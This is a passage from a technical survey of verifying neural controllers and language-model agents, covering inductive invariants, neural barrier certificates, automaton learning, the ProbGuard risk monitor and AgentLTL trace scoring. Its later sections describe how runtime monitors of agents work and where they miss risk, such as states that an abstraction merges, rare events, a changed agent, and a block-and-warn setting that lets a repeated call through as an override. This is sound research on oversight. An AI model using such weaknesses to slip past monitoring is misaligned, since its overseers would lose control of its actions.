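The toy network in the bounded case starts with its memory z at 0 and adds nothing to it for any permitted inputs, so the set containing only z = 0 is an inductive invariant. Since 0 satisfies z ≤ 2, the limit holds forever, and the proof needs only one step of calculation. That calculation has to be precise, because simple bounds allow z to rise from 0 to 1 in one step, which makes the set appear not to be an invariant.

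An obvious candidate for an invariant is the property itself. In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio tried this with an algorithm that checks whether any action the network might take in an acceptable state could lead to an unacceptable one. This check often fails even when the system is safe. For example, a nearly upright pole that is rotating fast is within an angle limit but will soon exceed it. The controller may never let the pole rotate that fast, but the angle limit alone does not rule out that state.

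The later method of Hosseini and colleagues searches from two directions at once. One search begins with the starting states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states form the minimal invariant. If all of them satisfy the property, it holds forever.

The search for a maximal invariant begins with every possible combination of physical and hidden state, whether or not a run can reach it. The program computes which combinations these can lead to after one step, then after two, and so on. If all the combinations possible after some number of steps satisfy the property, every real run satisfies it from then on, and the program only has to check the earlier steps separately.

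Either search can succeed where the other fails. In the toy network, the minimal search ends after one step, but the maximal search never ends, because if both inputs stay at zero, z keeps any value it starts with, including values above 2. The reverse happens in a system that starts at exactly 1, halves its state at every step, and has possible states from −4 to 4. The minimal search never ends, because it keeps finding new states (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on). The maximal search shrinks the whole range to between −1 and 1 in two steps, which proves that the state never exceeds 1.

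### The cart-pole results

In the cart-pole task of Hosseini and colleagues, a recurrent network receives the cart's position and the pole's angle, and pushes the cart left or right. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright. The property requires the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole within a given angle forever, whereas the competition's cart-pole benchmark covers only 10 seconds. The printed formula limits the angle on one side only, probably because of a misprint, so a pole falling the other way would not violate it.

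The researchers trained three networks and limited the search to a depth of nine steps and 10,000 seconds. The table gives the results, with times in seconds.

| Network | 4.5 degrees | 6 degrees | 9 degrees | 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | refuted, 2.7 | refuted, 2.3 | refuted, 2.0 | refuted, 2.3 |
| Two layers of 16 units | proved, 9.8 | proved, 5.3 | proved, 9.3 | proved, 11.7 |
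| One layer of 32 units | proved, 41.3 | timeout | stopped at 7,571 | timeout |

The row for the 32-unit network is inconsistent. An invariant that keeps the pole within 4.5 degrees also keeps it within 6, 9 and 18 degrees, so the 41-second proof should apply to all four columns. The program found a minimal invariant in the 4.5-degree column at step 3, and the states in that invariant do not depend on the angle limit, so it should have found the same one in the other columns.

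The 9-degree entry is a more serious problem. Its search stopped at step 8, before the depth limit, and the table marks no invariant for it. In the other two rows, only refutations have this pattern. If this entry is also a refutation, it contradicts the proof at 4.5 degrees. The longer version of the paper has the same figures.

Other entries are also hard to explain. The program refuted the 18-degree limit for the 16-unit network after a single step. A step lasts 0.02 seconds in the standard version of the task, so the pole would have to start rotating at more than 15 radians per second. No controller could then satisfy the limit, because the first push changes the pole's speed before it changes its angle. Yet the program reports that the two-layer network satisfies it.

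For three of the four limits, the proof for the two-layer network rests on a maximal invariant at step 1. At that step, the pseudocode tests whether all possible states satisfy the property. This test should fail, because the possible states include cart positions up to 4.8 units from the centre and the property allows only 1. The program may have used a smaller set of states or counted steps differently. Until someone reproduces these results, they are better evidence that the searches can finish quickly than that any of the three controllers is safe.

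### The pendulum results

In the second task, the pendulum starts in an uncertain position, and the network must swing it up by applying a torque. The property is that the free end eventually reaches a height of at least 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, where 1 is fully upright. The easiest target allows the pendulum to be about 32 degrees from vertical and the hardest about 8 degrees. The program searched up to 20 steps for either a deadline that every run meets or a lasso.

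| Network | Time in seconds for the four targets, easiest first |
|---|---|
| One layer of 10 units | 60, 32, 86, 183 |
| One layer of 20 units | 2,156, 6,903, 5,314, 6,012 |
| Two layers of 10 units | 8,626, then three timeouts |

Bound propagation alone settled none of these cases, so all of them needed the exact encoding. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the 10-unit network performed worst. Any refutation here depends on whether the program required a lasso to be a single run.

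The steps at which the searches ended are a further reason for caution. As the target gets harder, a refutation should come at the same step or earlier, because a run that avoids an easy target forever also avoids a harder one. A proof should come at the same step or later, because reaching a harder target takes at least as long. For the 10-unit network, the first three searches ended at steps 15, 13 and 19. These steps are not consistent with all proofs, all refutations, or a switch from proofs to refutations partway through.

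### Guessing a bound and then checking it

A verifier can also generate a candidate invariant and check it, instead of building one from reachable sets. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) does this for recurrent classifiers, which have no environment to control. The method replaces the recurrent network with a non-recurrent one of almost the same size, however many steps the property covers.

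They illustrate it with a unit that computes vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + xₜ), where v starts at 0 and each input x lies between −3 and 3. The question is whether v stays below 16 for five steps. The program tries the bound 3(t − 1) for vₜ₋₁, the memory entering step t. The bound holds at step 1, when the memory is 0. Each step adds at most 3, so if the bound holds at step t, the memory entering step t + 1 is at most 3t, which is the bound for that step.

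The program then turns the memory into an ordinary input that may take any value within this bound, and adds the time t as another input. At step 5 the memory is at most 12, so v is at most 15 and the property holds. Both checks cover a single pass through a loop-free network, so an existing open-loop verifier can run them.

For one memory unit, the program finds the slope of the bound by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values. If the slope is too small, the guessed bound fails its own check, and if it is too large, the bound is true but does not prove the property. Several memory units in one layer are harder to handle, because raising the bound on one can invalidate the bound on another. In that case, the program uses mixed-integer programming to find slopes that work together.

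Jacoby and colleagues compared their program, RnnVerify, with Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling method on a small speaker-recognition network. For 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

They also tested six networks of about 220 neurons, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps. Each query checked whether changing the input slightly at each step could make the runner-up speaker score higher than the original choice. RnnVerify proved this impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 queries, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the other 931 undecided. Longer sequences were harder because the guessed bounds keep growing with time, while the actual values usually do not.

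These proofs still cover only a limited time, because a bound that grows at every step eventually exceeds any fixed limit. A bound with a slope of zero avoids this problem because it doesn't grow. For the toy network of Hosseini and colleagues, the guess z ≤ 0 passes the check and proves that the limit of 2 holds for all time.

### Neural networks as certificates

A straight line is a very restrictive guess. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes research that uses neural networks as the guesses. Each network, trained on sample states, is a candidate certificate, a function whose properties imply that the requirement holds. A solver then checks whether the network has those properties for all states. This is usually an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution.

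For "always", the certificate is a barrier function B. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is above 0 at every bad state.
- No step leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is above 0.

The states where B is at most 0 then form an inductive invariant that contains no bad states. For example, suppose a system halves its state x at every step, starts between −1 and 1, and must never reach 2 or −2. A first attempt might be B(x) = x − 1. This fails because the solver finds that B is −3 at the bad state −2, where it should be positive. The program adds −2 to the training examples and trains again. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies all three conditions, and a network with two ReLU units can represent it exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

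The certificate for "eventually" is a ranking function V, which is never negative and falls by at least some fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal. V cannot fall forever, so every run must reach the goal. This method works for the example in which x starts above 0 and doubles at each step, even though no single deadline holds for every starting value. In that example, V(x) = −log₂ x is positive while x is below 1 and falls by exactly 1 at each step.

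*Neural Model Checking* (2024) extends the idea to general LTL formulas. It combines the system with an automaton that recognises violations by passing through marked states infinitely often. If a ranking function never rises, and falls by a fixed amount at each marked state, the run can visit marked states only finitely many times, so no violation is possible. When the solver finds a step that breaks these conditions, the program adds the step to its training data and repeats the process.

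The systems in that paper are hardware designs, not neural controllers, and the neural network is only the proof. Hardware has finitely many states, so LTL verification is decidable, but exhaustive methods can be slow. The paper reports that very small networks work well on a large set of hardware benchmarks. Training may still fail to find a ranking function when one exists, so a failure does not show that the property is false.

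Checking a candidate is often the slow part. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the SMT solver with linear bounds similar to those used in the closed-loop competition. Its method handles much larger barrier networks than the SMT-based programs it was compared with, but so far it can only check that a system stays within a safe set. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) lists the regions in which a ReLU barrier is linear and checks them with optimisation, calling an SMT solver only if necessary. Listing the regions takes most of the time.

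Another approach is to relax the conditions on the barrier. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses k-induction, which lets a proof rely on the last k steps instead of just one. A state that looks dangerous on its own may then not matter if no run could reach it after k safe steps. In the paper's experiments, this produced certificates where the ordinary conditions did not. The proof also depends on a model of the system derived from one recorded trajectory, and the SMT solver still limits the size of the problems.

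A certificate for a recurrent controller generally has to take the hidden state as an input too. For the Lunar Lander network, this would add 64 inputs to the function the solver has to check.

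## Checking a small model learned from a system's behaviour

The largest network listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Language models are much larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models.

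Verification faces other obstacles besides network size. The competition's 18 problems for VGGNet16 each concern small changes to a single image. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also contain more kinds of nonlinear function than simple classifiers, which makes their outputs harder to bound. To allow for this difficulty, the designers of the competition's vision-transformer benchmark cut the number of layers and attention heads in its two networks, which have only about 70,000 parameters each and label about 60% of images correctly. Researchers are working on larger transformers, and the competition report cites *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen that aims to verify large GPT models.

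Proving a property of one output would still be only a small part of verifying an agent. The language model runs once for each token it produces, so a single tool call can take hundreds of passes through the network. A closed-loop proof would have to cover all of these passes and the agent's environment. Outsiders also usually cannot inspect the weights of a commercial model.

The alternative is to learn a small model from the system's observed behaviour and verify that model. Researchers tried this on recurrent networks before applying it to agents.

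### Learning an automaton by queries

In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) studied networks that read a sequence of symbols and either accept or reject it. They checked whether such a network ever accepts a sequence that its specification rejects. The specification is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and also accepts or rejects it. Standard algorithms can translate many temporal properties into such automata.

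The method uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, to build a second automaton, called the hypothesis, that imitates the network. L* selects sequences, records how the network classifies each one, and groups the beginnings of sequences by how the network classifies their continuations.

Suppose a network should accept a sequence of approvals (A) and payments (P) if an approval comes before the first payment. The network rejects P but accepts AP, so L* assigns the empty sequence and A to different states. A and AA get the same verdict with every ending tried so far, so L* treats them as one state. After P, the network rejects every continuation L* tries, so L* assigns P to a third state.

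The program then compares this hypothesis with the specification. Both are finite automata, so an exact check is quick, and it has two possible outcomes:

- If the hypothesis accepts a forbidden sequence, the program runs the real network on that sequence. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the hypothesis was wrong, and L* uses the sequence to refine it.
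- If the hypothesis satisfies the specification, the program draws random sequences and looks for any that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. L* uses such a sequence to refine the hypothesis. If the program finds none, it reports that the property holds.

Suppose a fault makes the payment network also accept PPPP. The three-state hypothesis satisfies the rule, so the exact check passes, and only the random test can expose the fault. If that test includes PPPP, L* adds states to account for it. The next exact check then finds a forbidden sequence that the hypothesis accepts, and running that sequence on the network confirms the violation.

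A violation found this way is certain, because the network itself has accepted the sequence. A report that the property holds means only that, with confidence 1 − γ, the probability that the network wrongly accepts a randomly drawn sequence is below ε. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005. By their formula, the first random test then needs about 16,600 sequences, and later tests need slightly more.

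The guarantee depends on how the program draws the sequences. By default it picks every symbol with equal probability and stops after each one with a fixed probability, so the sequences may look nothing like the inputs the network receives in use. The program can also miss rare faults. With an alphabet of five symbols, it draws any particular sequence of ten with a probability below one in 9.7 million, so a network could accept a forbidden sequence of that length and still pass.

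### Contact sequences and random sampling

In one experiment, the networks had to recognise contact sequences, chains of people along which an infection could have spread. Khmelnitsky and colleagues took records of who met whom, and when, from seven settings, including a hospital, a high school and a conference. They trained one network per setting on sequences of 5 to 15 people, some valid and some with deliberate breaks. On average, the networks classified 99% of the test sequences correctly. The specification required only that each person in a chain had met the next, regardless of when.

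All seven networks violated the property. For each one, the method took an average of 0.41 seconds to find a counterexample consisting of two people who had never met. These counterexamples are shorter than any training sequence, so the 99% accuracy did not cover them. They would matter in practice only if someone gave the network such short sequences.

Random sampling also found a violation in all seven networks and took 0.48 seconds on average. Its counterexamples were 2 to 71 people long, and the longer ones make the underlying mistake harder to see. Only two, with five and seven people, were within the range of lengths used in training. A third method, which extracts an automaton and then checks it, also found pairs but took almost 11 minutes on average.

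The automata learned in this experiment had only two states, so they can hardly have been faithful copies of the networks. They were useful as a source of short sequences to try.

A second experiment used 30 networks that had learned randomly generated automata, with 138 specifications in total:

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time (s) | Average counterexample length | Average queries to the network |
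|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Learn and check together | 109 | 21 | 11 | 28,318 |

Random sampling found violations of 13 more specifications than the combined method, so the combined method missed at least that many. The combined method's speed advantage may also come partly from how the researchers set up the comparison. Under the paper's formulas, random sampling had to draw about 16.6 million sequences before it could report success, a thousand times as many as the combined method needed for its first test. A tighter calculation would have let random sampling stop much sooner.

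A loop in the automaton can reveal a whole family of errors, which random sampling cannot do. In one case, the counterexample was a, b, c, e, e, and its first four symbols formed a loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting sequence. They found such families for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

The specification can be any finite automaton, so unlike the unrolling methods for recurrent networks, this method is not limited to a fixed number of steps. However, the experiments covered classifiers on their own, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues left networks that act on an environment for future work.

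### From sequence classifiers to language-model agents

L* needs only the network's verdicts, so it could in principle query a transformer that classifies sequences. Using it on a language model that writes text is harder. L* has to try every symbol from every state, and a language model's symbols are tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. A model may have 100,000 or more tokens, so even a two-state automaton would require at least 200,000 queries. L* also assumes that each sequence has one fixed verdict, but a language model's answers vary.

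Methods for agents therefore tend to describe each moment of a run with a few facts and to include probabilities in the model. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) introduced a monitor of this kind, renamed ProbGuard in 2026. It estimates the probability that an agent will reach an unsafe state later in its run, and intervenes if the estimate is too high. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) contrasts this approach with monitors that use fixed logical rules. *ProMAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Markov transitions, but to forecast errors in groups of cooperating agents.

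### From traces to a Markov chain

ProbGuard describes each moment of a run by a list of predicates, statements that are either true or false. In one example, a household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The predicates "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on" are enough to define this hazard. Each of their four combinations is a state, one of which is unsafe, and a fifth state marks the end of the task. In general, k predicates give up to 2ᵏ combinations, although developers can rule out some combinations and transitions as impossible.

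The program collects traces from simulations or real use, converts every moment into one of these abstract states, and counts the moves between them. If n(s, t) is the number of observed moves from state s to state t, the estimated probability of that move is

P(s, t) = (n(s, t) + α) / Σᵤ (n(s, u) + α),

where the sum covers every state u that could possibly follow s. The small positive number α keeps a possible move from getting probability zero just because it never occurred in the traces. This adjustment is known as Laplace smoothing.

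The learned model is a Markov chain, so its predictions depend only on the current state. Probabilistic model checking can calculate the probability that a run satisfies a temporal property. ProbGuard uses probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) for its requirements, which adds probability limits to temporal operators. For example, P<0.05 [F hazard] requires the probability of eventually reaching the hazard to be below 5%.

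### Computing the risk

Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state s. Then

- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe,
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state,
- x(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) x(t) for every other state.

The last line sets the risk in a state equal to the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each state. This gives one linear equation per state.

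As an illustration, take three states: O (the fork is outside the microwave), I (the fork is inside and the power is off) and U (the fork is inside and the power is on, which is unsafe). A run can also end safely from O or I. Suppose the estimated probabilities are as follows:

| From | To O | To I | To U | Run ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| I | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

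Since x(U) = 1, the equations are

x(O) = 0.5x(O) + 0.1x(I)

x(I) = 0.2x(O) + 0.3x(I) + 0.3.

The first equation gives x(O) = 0.2x(I). Substituting this into the second gives 0.66x(I) = 0.3, so x(I) is about 0.45 and x(O) about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor would let the robot continue while the fork is outside and intervene as soon as the fork is inside.

The chain that Wang and Sun learned from their traces behaves similarly. The estimated risk is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. With their threshold of 0.05, the monitor intervenes two steps before the hazard. The monitor can stop the agent, ask the user, or take a preset action such as slowing a vehicle. It can also tell the language model why the risk is high and ask it to reconsider.

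The model checker takes about 430 milliseconds to calculate a risk. Because the chain stays fixed while the agent runs, ProbGuard can calculate the risk for every state in advance and look it up when needed. This reduced the time to between 5 and 29 milliseconds per decision for models with up to 16 states.

### Household robots

Wang and Sun tested the monitor on a language-model agent that performs household tasks in simulation. They compared the monitor with AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces fixed rules. A run can count as both unsafe and completed if the robot reaches its goal after passing through an unsafe state. The table shows some of the 2025 results.

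| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the risk exceeds 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop if the risk exceeds 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if the risk exceeds 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Ask the agent to reconsider if the risk exceeds 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a low threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most useful ones. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, ProbGuard had more unsafe runs and fewer completed tasks than AgentSpec. Asking the agent to reconsider was a better compromise, with fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec but also fewer completed tasks.

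The paper's abstract gives a completion rate of 80.4% for this last setting, measured relative to the agent without a monitor. The agent completed 47.7% of its tasks in this setting, compared with 59.4% without a monitor.

In the mode that stops the agent, ProbGuard used on average 12% fewer language-model tokens than AgentSpec, but a run that stops early uses fewer tokens anyway. Dantas and colleagues included the household study in their review. They gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they assessed across the field, because each rests on only one or two studies.

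### Warnings in simulated driving

The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation. Apollo is not a language-model agent, so this test shows how well the chain predicts trouble in another kind of system. Wang and Sun measured only how early the warnings came and did not test whether intervening would have prevented the violation.

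| Risk threshold | Scenarios with a warning | Longest warning (s) | Shortest warning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 of 7 | 38.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 23.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the 2026 version of the study, the setting that produced the 38.66-second warning also triggered a warning on every safe run. This makes the early warning less impressive, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would also catch every violation, and as early as possible.

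The estimates for one collision scenario help explain this. In it, the car turns left at a junction and may have to yield to oncoming traffic. The chain gave these probabilities of an eventual collision:

| State | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody with priority ahead, car slower than 0.5 km/h | 47% |
| Nobody with priority ahead, car faster than 0.5 km/h | 42% |
| Vehicle with priority ahead, car faster than 0.5 km/h | 57% |

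All three exceed 0.3, so a car in any of these states triggers a warning at that threshold. Only the last exceeds 0.5. A warning at 0.5 is more informative but leaves less time to react. In this scenario, it came less than 2 seconds before the collision, compared with 24 seconds at 0.3.

The estimates are high partly because Wang and Sun used situations already known to produce violations. The 47% risk therefore applies to runs in that test, not to ordinary left turns.

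### What the statistical guarantee covers

ProbGuard guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of traces, the learned chain's estimate of the risk is within ε of the true risk. The true risk is that of an unknown Markov chain that is assumed to generate the agent's abstract states. If the agent's behaviour does not follow such a chain, the guarantee does not apply.

Meeting the bound takes many observations. Wang and Sun give an example with ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, in which the agent has left one state 400 times. Their formula requires about 1,087 departures from that state, so they would need more traces. The 2026 experiments used 30 traces per scenario, fewer than the bound requires.

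Small errors in the transition probabilities can also cause large errors in the risk. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of an accident, a 1% chance of finishing and a 98% chance of staying in the same state. Its risk of an eventual accident is 50%. If the chance of an accident is really 2% per step and the chance of finishing is still 1%, the risk is 67%. The 2026 proof accounts for this amplification by requiring more data, while the stopping rule in the 2025 version does not.

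The bound also assumes the observations are independent. Wang and Sun call this assumption idealised but argue it is reasonable in practice, because each run starts with a newly drawn task and environment. This makes separate runs independent, but not successive steps within a run.

### A changed agent, rare events and merged states

If a developer replaces the language model, rewrites its prompt or gives it a new tool, the old traces no longer describe the agent. The chain may then underestimate the risk even if it met the bound for the previous version. The developer has to collect new traces, or keep updating the estimates during use and accept that they will be unreliable at first.

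Rare events are difficult for a different reason. A margin of error of 0.05 is too large for checking a limit of 0.05. In the fork example, the estimated risk at the start was 0.04, so the true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.09. Cutting the margin to 0.005 would take roughly 100 times as many observations.

Wang and Sun handle missing data with Laplace smoothing, which prevents the chain from treating an unobserved but possible move as impossible. But the probability it assigns depends on the smoothing parameter α. If a state has four possible successors and one of them never occurred in 100 departures, α = 1 gives that move about a 1% probability, while α = 0.1 gives it about 0.1%. The true probability might be one in a million or, if there are few traces, several per cent.

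More data cannot correct an abstraction that merges states with different risks. Suppose an office agent reads a secret key in half of its runs, and has a 20% risk of leaking it in those runs and no risk in the others. If no predicate records whether the agent has read the key, the chain merges both cases into one state with a 10% risk. With a threshold of 15%, the monitor would never intervene, even though the risk exceeds the threshold in half of the runs. More traces would only make the 10% estimate more precise.

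Wang and Sun choose their predicates from the safety rules, so that the chain contains every fact needed to recognise a violation. For traffic laws that depend on recent events, they look back over the last 100 time frames and add a predicate that records whether the car has broken the law. Predicting a violation, however, may require other facts. For example, a robot told to heat a fork and one told to wash it start in the same abstract state, even though the first is much more likely to end up with a fork in a running microwave.

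Wang and Sun learn a separate chain for each task or driving environment to avoid mixing such cases. They suggest combining the chains into a Markov decision process, which would treat the choice of task or environment as an action. Until then, each new task needs its own traces, and an office agent that receives different instructions every day might never repeat a task often enough to provide them.

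Adding predicates separates more cases but quickly increases the data needed, because twenty predicates allow up to about a million states and the bound applies to each one. Wang and Sun left out benchmarks for email, calendar and banking agents because their fixed goals and predictable tools make violations easier to predict. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work for real office agents, whose goals and tool responses vary much more.

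## A language-model agent scored against a written procedure

In the Python library requests, the function `request` is in src/requests/api.py. When researchers asked an agent where to find it, the agent listed the contents of three directories, opened the file and answered with its path. A model that had seen this library often in training could give the same path from memory without opening any files. Both runs would get the same result on a test of the answer alone. But if a new version of the library moved the function, the first agent would still find it, while the model answering from memory would give the old path.

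AgentLTL, the July 2026 framework whose developers ran this test, scores an agent's trace instead of its answer. Because it scores a finished run, it doesn't have to estimate what the agent will do, as ProbGuard does, but it needs a precise statement of what the agent should have done.

### Turning tool calls into events

AgentLTL records each tool call as an event with a name, arguments, a result and a position. In the run above, the event for opening the file has the name read_file, the file's path as its argument, the file's text as its result, and position 4, counting from 0.

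Rules combine ready-made statements about these events, for example that the agent called a tool, called it with certain arguments or called it exactly three times. A rule can also cover every item in a list drawn from the trace. For example, a rule can require that the agent read every file named in its answer. If the list is empty, the rule holds automatically.

The language includes all the usual temporal operators, but they add little to the ready-made statements, which already describe the whole trace. "The agent called pay" is true at every position if the agent calls pay anywhere in the trace, so adding "always" or "eventually" changes nothing. Only statements that users program themselves can depend on the position. Rules about order therefore mainly use statements such as Before(a, b), which is true if the first call to a comes before the first call to b.

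Before(approve, pay) differs from the approval rule for the invoice agent because it is false if either call never happens. An agent that is refused approval and rightly pays nothing would therefore violate it. AgentLTL can also compare particular occurrences, such as the second approval and the second payment, which is useful if each payment needs its own approval.

### Six layers and one score

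For their benchmark, the developers generate the rules automatically from a reference trace, a correct run of the same task. The rules fall into six layers with different weights:

| Layer | Requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the wrong one | 2 |
| 2 | Arguments that follow from the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
| 3 | The full sequence of calls appears in order | 4 |
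| 4 | Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3 |
| 5 | The agent calls each tool the right number of times | 3 |
| 6 | All arguments are exactly right, including calculated ones | 1 |

The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (total weight).

In one of the simplest tasks, the agent fetches a list of numbers with tool_a, passes each even number to tool_b and each odd number to tool_c, and adds up the results with tool_d. In a published run, the list is 8, 2, 46. All three numbers are even, and tool_b returns 11 for each, so the answer is 33. Six constraints apply, with weights in parentheses: the agent calls tool_a (2), it calls tool_d (2), tool_a comes before tool_d (3), tool_b comes before tool_d (4), there are at least three calls to tool_b (3), and there are at least three processing calls in total (3). The weights add up to 17.

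The actual run satisfies all six. Two hypothetical shortcuts also give the answer 33. An agent could call tool_b once and guess that the other two results are the same, or make all three calls and do the addition itself. The last column gives the results when the two ordering constraints have a weight of 1 each.

| Run | Weight violated | Score | Score with lower ordering weights |
|---|---|---|---|
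| Follows the procedure | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guesses two results | 3 + 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Adds without tool_d | 2 + 3 + 4 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

With the standard weights, the run that does the addition without the tool scores worse than the run that guesses, because its one missing call also violates both ordering constraints. With the lower weights, the run that guesses scores worse. The ranking of the two runs therefore depends on the choice of weights, which the logic does not determine.

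The developers gave exact arguments a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes many later arguments wrong. So if each layer has one constraint, an agent that calls the right tools in the right order but gets every argument wrong still scores 0.83. That score may be reasonable for arithmetic exercises, but a bank would not accept it for an agent that sent payments to the wrong accounts. Some violations should fail a run outright, which a weighted average does not allow.

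### Seven models on twelve procedures

The benchmark has 12 workflow templates, including loops that stop at a target, choices between tools, nested loops and graph searches. Each template has five difficulty levels, with longer lists or loops at higher levels but the same procedure. The tools are eight simple arithmetic functions with names like tool_c, so a model cannot guess the procedure from the names. Each of the seven models tested completed 360 runs, six for every combination of template and level.

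| Model | Compliance | Correct answers | Full sequence in order | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 99% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 43% | 69% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 83% | 45% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 51% | 29% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 94% | 15% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 33% | 11% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 56% | 12% | 25% |

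Compliance and correctness often diverge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but met only 15% of the sequence constraints, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed procedures well but got most answers wrong. On one template, Gemma-4-26B scored 0.97 for compliance but answered only 7% of tasks correctly. Across all model and template combinations, the correlation between the two measures was 0.60.

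The failures were mostly in the order of calls. Every model met at least 86% of the constraints on the number of calls, so the models mostly chose the right tools and used them about as often as they should. Order violations were most common in templates that combine several patterns, such as a loop inside a list operation.

The developers attribute many of these violations to models that skip calls or issue several at once when the procedure requires them in sequence. The benchmark's tools always return the same output for the same input and change nothing, so issuing independent calls together cannot affect the answer. This may explain how DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be so accurate while following the required order so poorly. Ignoring the order would be dangerous with a tool that changes a database the next call reads.

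### Blocking calls that break a rule

AgentLTL can also check each call before it runs and block any that would violate a constraint. This works only for safety properties, so AgentLTL checks liveness properties when the run ends.

The developers tried two settings. Under block-and-warn, the agent receives a warning and can try something else, but if it immediately repeats the same call, AgentLTL allows it as a deliberate override. Under soft-block, repeated violations end the run. Block-and-warn therefore does not guarantee compliance, unlike the enforcement method for which Kamath and colleagues give a proof. The table shows the change from the unblocked runs in percentage points.

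| Model | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct answers, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct answers, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1 | −15 | +3 | −8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −5 | −3 | −8 | −1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +6 | −6 | −11 | −23 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +17 | +40 | +9 | −1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +9 | −23 | 0 | −30 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +10 | −3 | +1 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +27 | +23 | −7 | −23 |

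Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised average accuracy by about two points, but only because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models became less accurate, which does not fit the developers' statement that the setting helps most models on both measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been solving tasks in its own order, and its accuracy fell by 23 points when block-and-warn prevented this.

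Soft-block lowered accuracy for every model. Of the three settings, it gave the lowest accuracy for five models and the lowest compliance for three. Ending a run removes the chance to recover from a mistake and could leave a real transaction half done.

Models rarely repeated a blocked call. The rate was highest for warnings about arguments, at 4%. However, any different call counts as heeding the warning, even if it is also wrong. Gemma-4-26B triggered about 96,000 of the 135,000 blocks, or more than 260 per run, so it often replaced one bad call with another.

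The gains may also be larger than they would be in a deployed system. Because the constraints come from a solved version of the task, a block can reveal that the agent has chosen the wrong branch. In real use, a block could do this only if someone had written a rule that works out the right branch from earlier results.

### Training on the score

The developers also used the score to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on 300 short tasks with 16 attempts at each. Compliance made up half of the reward, the answer a quarter, and similarity to the reference trace a quarter. Similarity is e⁻ᵈ, where d counts the edits needed to turn one trace into the other, with a missing or extra call counting as 1 and a call with wrong arguments as ½. A run with one extra call and one call with wrong arguments has a similarity of e^(−1.5), or 0.22.

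| Test | Tasks | Compliance before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns left out of training | 39 | 0.63, 0.80 | 8%, 46% |
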